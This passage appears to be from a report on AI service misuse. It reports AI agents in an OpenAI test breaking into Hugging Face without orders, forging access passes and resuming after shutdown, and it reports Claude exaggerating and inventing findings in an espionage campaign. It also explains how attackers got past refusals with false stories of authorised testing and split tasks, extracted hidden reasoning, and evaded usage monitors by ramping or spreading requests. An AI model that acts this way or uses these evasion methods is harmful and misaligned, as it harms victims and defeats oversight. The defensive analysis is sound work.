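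Signatures would have been little help, because the agents had real credentials. They found 14 users' access keys in a public dataset and could have published files from those accounts. They also stole a secret key that Hugging Face used to sign access passes, then used it to forge a pass and download a user's private file. The system accepted the forged pass because it could check only that the pass was signed with the right key. The agents did not publish altered software, and Hugging Face verified that its released packages were clean.

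Hugging Face noticed the attack because it used AI to sort security alerts and connect the suspicious ones. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. Willison quotes the company's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

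OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that agents in the test were scanning its internal network, but the staff on duty advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software that supplied their programs. It shut down that copy of the software, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Within two days the agents were online through a different flaw. The staff would probably have waited longer before restarting if they had found a human intruder with the same access.

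Nobody had ordered the break-in, so OpenAI could also try to make the models less inclined to attack. It found that the instructions and software used in its ordinary products can reduce the models' tendency to break into outside systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. This helps protect against a model that cheats on its own initiative, but a person who wants to break in would give the model different instructions. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like these deliberately.

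## Customers who attack others: the espionage campaign run on Claude

Some customers of AI services order break-ins like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which agents carried out without orders. The provider has to find these customers among the far larger number of people who use the same models for ordinary work. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, suggested looking for them in records of how customers use the service.

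### Looking for misuse in usage records

Javadi and colleagues considered services that each did one general task, such as recognising faces, labelling objects or translating text. One customer might use object recognition to run a warehouse and another to run video surveillance. Customers could sign up with a few clicks, so the provider often knew little about their plans. But it already counted their requests to bill them, and those records might also reveal misuse.

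A provider that can foresee what a particular misuse would look like can search for its traits. For example, a customer using face recognition for mass surveillance might send requests at a very high rate, submit pictures of crowds, or search for the same person in many unrelated pictures. Some traits appear only when the provider compares a customer's use of different services. A customer who searches the same pictures for both placards and faces, for instance, may be identifying protesters.

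Javadi and colleagues also proposed looking for anomalies, because nobody can list every misuse in advance. The provider builds a profile of normal use and investigates departures from it, as network security teams do when traffic suddenly changes. But this will also flag an honest company that has just launched a popular product.

The profile can describe one tenant (a single customer of the shared service) or many. Comparing a tenant with its own past shows sudden changes, while comparing it with other tenants shows unusual behavior, provided that most customers behave well. Comparing across tenants can also connect accounts that work together, which matters when attackers spread their requests over several accounts.

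Finally, the provider can examine metadata or content. Metadata includes a request's time, size and source internet address, while content is the submitted picture or text and the model's answer. A provider can measure a request rate from metadata, but needs content to count the different people in a customer's pictures. Javadi, Norval and colleagues showed in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* that a provider could estimate that number by grouping the numerical codes the service computes for each face. So to find out whether a customer is watching a population, the provider would have to analyse the same faces itself.

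The 2020 proposal barely discusses customers who know that the provider is watching. Such a customer could evade an alarm based on past behaviour by increasing their requests gradually. If the alarm goes off when requests double within a week, a customer who increases them by 50% a week never sets it off, but after 12 weeks sends about 130 times as many as at the start (1.5^12). The later work does list circumvention as something to consider when designing an alarm.

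### Privacy and liability

Monitoring also created legal problems under European law as it stood in 2020, as Javadi and colleagues described. A provider that examines requests for its own purposes becomes responsible for the personal data in them. If some of that data is specially protected, the provider would probably need the explicit consent of the people it concerns. These are often people other than the customer, such as strangers in the customer's photographs, and the provider can't find out who they are without first processing the photographs.

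The other problem was liability. European law protected companies that unknowingly stored unlawful material for their users, but they had to remove it quickly once they learned of it. Javadi and colleagues were unsure whether this protection covered AI services, since the provider's model does much of the processing. If it did, a provider that monitored its customers might lose the protection, so it could be safer to "play dumb". They thought a law requiring providers to monitor might remove the consent problem by giving providers another legal basis for using the data.

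Aggregate figures, such as the number of requests per day, raise fewer of these problems because they are unlikely to count as personal data. But they also show less about what a customer is doing, since a busy programmer and a busy hacker may send similar numbers of requests. This limitation became more important once AI services could write and run programs.

### The campaign of September 2025

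In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected customers who were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

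The operators built software that ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave them ordinary security-testing tools. A person chose each target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

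Anthropic estimated from the number and timing of the requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At times the model carried out several operations a second, much faster than a person could have directed them one by one.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got round this by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Honest security testers do much the same work with permission from the owner of the systems, and Claude had no way to check whether the operators had that permission. Refusals work well against curious users who give up when refused, but a determined attacker can try again with a different false explanation.

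The false explanation worked long enough for the attackers to start the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected it because the activity was so sustained, but has not explained exactly what triggered the detection. This is consistent with the suggestion that a pattern of use can reveal misuse that no single request would.

The investigation lasted ten days, and Anthropic's staff used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. An early ban stops one account from doing more damage, but it also warns the attacker, who may abandon other accounts before investigators connect them.

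The victims may have remained at risk after the bans. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had given other teams access to the victims' systems, and those teams would not have needed the banned Claude accounts to use it.

Claude's mistakes slowed down the attackers, who had to check its results. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. A provider can't count on such mistakes as a defence, because it is trying to make its models more reliable for its other customers.

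### What outside experts doubted

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more qualified account of the model's independence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the hardest part was building the software around Claude, and that people had done it. The estimate of 80 to 90% leaves out that development because it covers only tactical work. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, called it "a hybrid model" in which AI coordinated the work under human direction, which also seems to fit Klein's account.

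Other critics wanted more evidence. Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can look for them in their logs. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published none, so defenders could not tell whether they had been victims. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with partners, which helped only those partners. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, added that nobody outside the company knew how often people had intervened or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as quickly.

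The case for Chinese involvement is also hard to check. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, because many people share them and an attacker could imitate them. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the campaign and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the conclusion at the time.

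Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American service likely to catch them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Anthropic has since reported that operators linked to Russia, Iran and China used Claude for espionage or surveillance, often while hiding their locations. These later cases make her explanation less necessary. The simpler explanation is that the hackers wanted a good model and accepted the risk of losing an account.

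Murray also pointed to the low success rate. If "a handful" means three to five of 30 targets, the group succeeded against 10 to 17% of them. That would be poor for a company selling security tests, but a spy may need to break into only one government agency, and failed attempts take less human effort when software does most of the work. These critics questioned how much Claude did, how well it did it and who gave the orders, but none offered evidence that the break-ins had not happened.

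### What 832 banned accounts had in common

A single campaign can't show what most attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only those banned accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

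The accounts most often used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two thirds of them (560) used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The team gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or possible consequences were. Security analysts more often multiply such factors. If a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally makes a program that can spread between computers, multiplying would give a score of zero because the beginner had no malicious intent, while adding still gives the case some weight. Guru and colleagues wanted this because the provider should know that its model can produce such a program, whether or not anyone intended it. The score therefore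 ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving from preparation to work inside their victims' networks, and they found more techniques for such work in the second half. But they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

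For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times better at catching accounts of medium or higher risk while making no progress with low-risk ones. Suppose there were 300 malicious accounts of medium or higher risk and 600 of low risk in each half-year. If Anthropic first caught a third of each, it would have 100 of the riskier accounts and 200 of the others, so 33% would be riskier. If it later caught 250 of the riskier accounts and still only 200 of the others, the proportion would be 56%, although the attackers had not changed. Such an improvement is possible, since Anthropic was deliberately looking for the riskier accounts, but it is large for six months. A change in which accounts left enough detail for the study could have had a similar effect.

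The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk score. The correlation between the two was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. A few years ago, that many might have pointed to a skilled and well-funded group, but now a model can supply the knowledge for each one. The espionage group of 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did.

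Guru and colleagues attribute that group's score to how its software linked the techniques, which let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next and decide what to do at each. MITRE's catalogue lists the individual steps but had no entry for linking them this way, so a defender who counts steps will miss it. The attackers' technical skill predicted the score no better than the number of techniques did, with a correlation of 0.28 once the team had removed skill from the score itself.

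Lateral movement was the best single sign of a high score, but only a modest one. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of the difference may come from how the score works, because a model that operates inside a victim's network contributes more to the harm than one that only drafts code.

Anthropic has used these findings to extend its classifiers, which automatically label requests or accounts as harmful or harmless, and its probes, which read a model's internal activity. It also blocks some requests on its most capable models as they arrive, such as those for ransomware. It sends work that could serve either attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals.

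### The wider misuse of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including ones involving hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance, weapons and biology. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

The method of the 2025 campaign later spread to much smaller groups, partly because anyone can now download similar attack software. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14 of them. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack is no longer strong evidence of who is behind it.

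A Russian espionage group also used AI agents to automate evading detection. The agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious software, then altered and retested it until none did. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues described people using VirusTotal in this way, but agents can repeat the process without waiting for a person. A new detection rule may therefore gain defenders much less time than before.

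Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but responded less consistently to later, less direct requests. In a Chinese police case, it refused to help write a report on suppressing unrest, then helped after the user rephrased the request. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic says it is using these failures to train its models and design new safeguards.

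Sometimes the model could not have recognised the harm from the conversation. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were AI characters advertised as human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app. Only someone who could compare them with the advertising and the payments would have seen the fraud.

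Filters did make a difference in biology. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used some of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked this work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weak models gave limited help, mainly with clerical tasks, data analysis and planning. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference, because the classifiers were meant to stop novices from making known weapons and because the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such fields, and that the provider also needs to know who the user is.

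Only one of the September cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable. The company mentions these models' stronger safeguards, which probably helped. But the public can't freely use the Mythos models, and the list would not include undetected cases.

Banning an account often didn't keep its operator out. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days under new identities. The platform also started using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

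A ban also can't undo work that a customer has already finished. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the security service's own computers with a different model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. A developer faces the same difficulty when somebody has stolen its model weights.

Many of the propaganda campaigns had little effect for reasons unrelated to the ban. One network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but few real readers responded. Russian state media reached more people because they already had an audience. The volume of material a model produces is therefore a poor measure of harm, as is the number of techniques used in a cyberattack.

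### Misuse that nobody finds

Providers can count only the misuse they find. If Anthropic reports more cases one year than the year before, there may be more attackers, its staff may have become better at finding them, or both. A provider that didn't look for misuse would have no cases to report, and its service might appear to be the safest.

Tips from outsiders give some idea of what a provider misses. Anthropic found two of the nine propaganda operations in the September report through such tips. One tip came from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed people returning to its service after it had acted against them. Anthropic then found a related operation in Kenya on its own service. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how much a provider misses, but they show that internal monitoring had not found everything.

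With more tips, a provider could estimate what share of malicious accounts it catches. Suppose outsiders report 40 malicious accounts and the provider has already found 30 of them. If the 40 are typical, the provider catches about three quarters of all malicious accounts. They probably aren't typical, because journalists notice fake news sites more easily than secret break-ins. The true figure for espionage could therefore be much lower. The provider can also hire testers to imitate attackers and count how many its monitoring catches. The result depends on how well the testers imitate real attackers' efforts to avoid detection.

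Each provider also sees only part of an operation. The dating company used models from several providers for different jobs, and Anthropic could recognise the whole scheme only by looking beyond the chats. Companies can share what they know about such customers, as OpenAI did, but this means passing on information about people who had no chance to defend themselves.

Privacy agreements create another gap, because under some of them the provider does not keep a business customer's requests and answers. These agreements protect trade secrets and medical records, but the chikungunya platform used a service with this arrangement to hide what its users requested. Without stored content, investigators have to rely mainly on metadata and on what a classifier catches at the time. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely.

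Retaining conversations intrudes on users' privacy, as the September cases illustrate. Anthropic's investigators knew that one of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was being interviewed by another. They had good reason to examine that account, but the same system could reveal similar details about any user. A provider can reduce the intrusion by having software examine most of the traffic and letting staff read conversations only after an alert. The number of innocent people whose conversations staff read then depends on how often the alerts are wrong.

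### Ninety-nine true alerts and 9,999 false ones

Suppose that a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The number of alerts is then

0.99 × 100 = 99 true alerts, and
0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged accounts is malicious, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of malicious accounts and 99% of honest ones. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off 101 honest customers for every attacker. If an analyst spent half an hour on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for three people.

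A second check can shorten the list. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 89 malicious accounts and 100 honest ones remain. Almost half of the remaining alerts are then true, and an analyst could review them all in less than three weeks. But the two checks together miss 11 attackers instead of 1.

Like the two-filter example, this calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. That assumption can fail even with honest customers, because security testers write code that looks like an attack and may set off both checks for the same reason. If 1,000 of the 9,999 false alerts come from testers and the second check flags them all too, about 1,090 honest accounts remain flagged instead of 100.

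An attacker can break the assumption on purpose. If both checks read the content of requests, a convincing story about authorised testing may get the attacker past both. Suppose the first check still catches 99 malicious accounts because it reacts to the code, but the second wrongly accepts the story four times out of five. The second check then keeps only about 20 of those accounts flagged. The table shows how quickly the second check loses its value.

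| Accounts remaining | Malicious | Honest | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After the first check | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| After an independent second check | 89 | 100 | Nearly half |
| If the second check also flags 1,000 honest testers | 89 | 1,090 | 1 in 13 |
| If attackers also deceive the second check | 20 | 1,090 | 1 in 56 |

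Attackers don't need to know in advance which story will work. Two independent checks catch a malicious account about 89% of the time. If an attacker opens ten accounts with ten different stories, and each has an 11% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69.

The attacker can then use the successful story for every new account. The provider's catch rate for this attacker may fall from 89% to almost zero, while its figures for everyone else stay the same. A provider could make successful stories harder to find by varying the delay before each ban, so that the attacker can't tell which request caused it. But the account might attack someone during the delay, so this is reasonable only if the provider can block the harmful requests until the ban.

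The second check helps more if it uses information that the attacker can't change without giving something up. Making up a false story takes almost no effort, but slowing down sacrifices speed, which was much of the reason for using Claude in the 2025 campaign. At two requests a second, 10,000 requests take about 83 minutes. An attacker who slows down to one a minute to look like a person needs a week, which gives both the provider and the victim more time to notice.

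The attacker could instead divide the 10,000 requests among 20 accounts, each sending one every ten seconds, and finish in the same 83 minutes. Checking one tenant at a time might find nothing unusual, but comparing tenants could reveal that all 20 accounts had sent requests about the same victim's network or had paid with related cards. Accounts opened on the same day would be easier to connect than older ones with different owners, which is one reason attackers also use stolen accounts.

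## Customers who copy the model or resell access: distillation and stolen accounts

Customers can also harm the provider itself. A rival can train its own model on the answers of the provider's model, and a thief can use or resell access that somebody else pays for. Both tend to spread their requests over many accounts, often in other people's names, so that each account looks like an ordinary customer's.

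### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. A developer collects questions of the kind the student should learn to answer, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It then trains the student to predict each reply one token at a time. If x is a question and the teacher's reply consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

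L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over the whole reply. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to L, while one at 0.95 adds only 0.05. After enough replies, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights. Caps on outgoing data, like those RAND suggests, therefore can't prevent it unless they are so strict that the provider can hardly serve its customers.

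Replies that show the steps of a solution are especially useful for distillation. If the teacher model answers only "391" when asked for 17 × 23, the student model has just a number to imitate. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, the student can learn a method. Distillers therefore try to obtain a model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working on a problem.

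Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and the requests look the same whether or not the model's owner has agreed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". Any business might send that, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

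### The February accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 13 million from MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

The companies bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

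Anthropic identified the companies mainly from metadata. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise, but details of the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

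Some of the requests had other uses in training. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. They also asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

### Alibaba and the September report

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. In the letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

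Anthropic's September report raised the count to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, the most the company had measured. The report doesn't give a total number of accounts, but it describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second that Alibaba moved its traffic to after Anthropic banned the first. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

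Claude's answers normally leave out its full reasoning. Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude include it, and trained three generations of Qwen on the responses. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-training software. A filter designed to detect distillation would probably not flag those requests, because they are ordinary programming work.

Moonshot and DeepSeek had meanwhile started forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot passed off Claude's replies as those of its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. The forwarded requests are particularly hard to recognise by their content because they are real questions from real people.

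The average number of requests per account was often low. The table divides Anthropic's totals by the accounts and days it reported.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
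| Xiaomi, replayed conversations | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |

A programmer could easily send 26 requests a day. The true rates were probably higher, because many accounts would have been active for only part of the period before Anthropic banned them. Even so, only Alibaba's peak would clearly stand out, and a customer running several coding agents might match it.

The distiller may not need an account. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests MiniMax wanted to collect its users' conversations. The provider can ban the intermediary but can't recover conversations the intermediary has already sold.

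### A security problem or a commercial dispute

Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published its article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes the researcher Tian Feng, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" to keep its monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. The Chinese government has also rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

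Distillation is not universal in China. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff the company refuses to distil other companies' models. Some employees blame this policy for ByteDance's models falling behind its Chinese competitors'. If they are right, distillation gives a real advantage, though employees of a company that has fallen behind have a motive to blame something other than their own work.

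There is a good case for calling this a commercial dispute. Fortune (2026) questioned where "industry standard practice begins". It wrote of violations of corporate law, but the statement it quoted from Anthropic alleged only breaches of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, and used the June letter to ask Congress to tighten limits on chip exports and penalise developers who distil without permission.

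Anthropic replies that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It says its research found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about either. This would make distillation a security problem, but Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect. A developer can also train a model without distillation and release it without safeguards, so the danger depends on how much distillation adds to what the developer could build alone.

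The case for treating distillation as a security problem is stronger where the distillers used fraud. Proxy services open accounts with stolen cards and keys, and the owners of those cards and keys are victims however the answers are used. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek also had no way of knowing that their requests went to an American company. One request that DeepSeek forwarded contained working login details for a Russian government database.

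### Storm-2139

Customers usually send an API key, a secret string that identifies their account, when they use an AI service from their own software. Microsoft's keys have 52 random characters, so nobody can feasibly guess one, but anyone who copies a key can use the service as if they were its owner. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use automated searches to find them.

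In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibited. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group had stolen the keys from several companies and used them to build a service, which included an easy-to-use program for making images and a relay that attached the stolen keys to each request. The service's users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

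Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators (who wrote the tools), providers (who adapted and supplied them, often for payment) and users. The program showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them find wording that would get through. Three of the users Microsoft identified did not appear to have made anything prohibited. A reseller with only such customers might have gone undetected for much longer, since prohibited content led to the scheme's discovery.

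When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the customer and offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. This works well for a company whose own users have misbehaved. If someone has stolen the customer's key, the email goes to the victim, who can replace the key, but the thief may have keys from other companies.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members then speculated about one another's names and emailed the company's lawyers to blame each other. Others published the lawyers' personal details. By the end of February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect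 possible criminal investigations.

Within about two months, the lawsuit had disrupted the service and exposed the identities of some of its members. Microsoft also claimed a "powerful deterrent impact", but the members' reaction shows only that they were frightened. Microsoft was still preparing to refer people to the police, and a civil judgment may be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

### The market in stolen keys

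By 2026 the trade had spread well beyond forbidden images. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who steal keys to sell them, or to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so the requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. Another criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other secrets.

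Thieves also target AI companies. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked one AI company's automated testing system into revealing the company's keys for several providers, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves took keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

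Buyers of cheap access can also become victims. One group sold discounted access to "Claude" but sent buyers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details and passed them to other resellers.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on keys its buyers have stolen. Buyers paste in the keys, set a spending limit and choose targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which the security company Bitsight could not verify. Another seller offered GLM, an open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, against an official price of $1.12. The 95% discount isn't proof of theft, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

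In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with either cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that they were finding simple weaknesses much faster, not exploiting new ones. Closing down the resellers would make these attacks harder but wouldn't stop them, because attackers who lost access to a hosted model could switch to an open one.

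### The Shanghai case

Resellers can also open free accounts in bulk instead of stealing keys. IT之家 (2026) reported in November that a Shanghai court had convicted a man surnamed Zong of illegally obtaining data from a computer system. The victim was a platform that sells images and video made by other companies' models and pays those companies for each request.

Zong found an interface that the platform had not opened to the public. He then used AI-written scripts and email addresses he had bought to register nearly 300,000 free accounts, and sold cheap images and video through his own website. He got around the platform's limit on registrations from each internet address. When the platform started requiring an electronic signature on requests in January 2026, he forged the signatures with AI tools. The company noticed the abnormal traffic in March and went to the police.

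By then Zong had sent more than 290,000 requests, or about one per account. No limit on requests per account could have stopped him without stopping every new customer. He had earned only about 34,000 yuan (under $5,000). The court fined him 40,000 yuan and gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence. That punishment might deter someone who makes so little, but only if the police can find the reseller, which is much harder if the reseller is abroad.

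### Linking accounts

To find these schemes, a provider can search for accounts that share payment cards, networks or patterns of behaviour, and group them together. One shared detail is weak evidence, because a large service has so many accounts. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If 1 unrelated pair in 1,000 happens to use the same network, that alone links 500 million pairs. Suppose that similar payment details and similar working hours are each equally rare. If the three coincidences are independent, only

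500,000,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 500

unrelated pairs will share all three.

These signals aren't independent, though, because colleagues in one office use the same network, may pay with the same company card, and work the same hours. Similar prompts aren't conclusive either, since a popular app may send the same instructions for all its users. Better evidence appears after a ban, when the same unusual prompts resume from new accounts with no visible connection to the old ones.

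Distillers also try to remove the links between their accounts. Alibaba's accounts used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and home internet connections. Some of them also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the accounts in one network may not all serve the same company. Anthropic tries to find the organisation behind a network before acting, so that it can ban all the accounts together, but the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

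An honest customer may lose access because of what someone else on the same network does. People who buy through a reseller are especially at risk. In one case, Anthropic traced a single account to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days.

### Limits, keys and hidden reasoning

Rate limits make distillation more expensive because the distiller has to open more accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to send 3 million requests a day. That is a serious obstacle, but one proxy service already had 20,000 accounts. The same limit would also stop an honest programmer whose agents send 500 requests in an afternoon. A provider can disrupt honest users less by applying a stricter limit to new accounts, or one shared limit to a group of accounts that it has linked.

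Short-lived keys would be useless to thieves who search old apps and published code. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly or move to its identity system, which issues login tokens instead. Thieves can steal those credentials too, and teiss, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Storm-2139 did. Anthropic also found malicious programs that stay on a victim's computer and send each new login to the thief. Honest customers would need extra software to renew the keys, and their service would stop working if the renewal failed.

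Anthropic shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning so that copied answers are less useful. One lab distilling Claude tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting the reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Others asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language. Distillers also revealed the reasoning by editing the earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed, so Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from doing this.

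These restrictions also affect honest developers. Someone whose coding agent has made a strange mistake may want to read its reasoning, and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong. Developers also have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as removing a customer's personal details. A provider also cannot simply forbid Claude to explain its reasoning in an answer, because students and programmers routinely ask for explanations.

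### Sharing signals between providers

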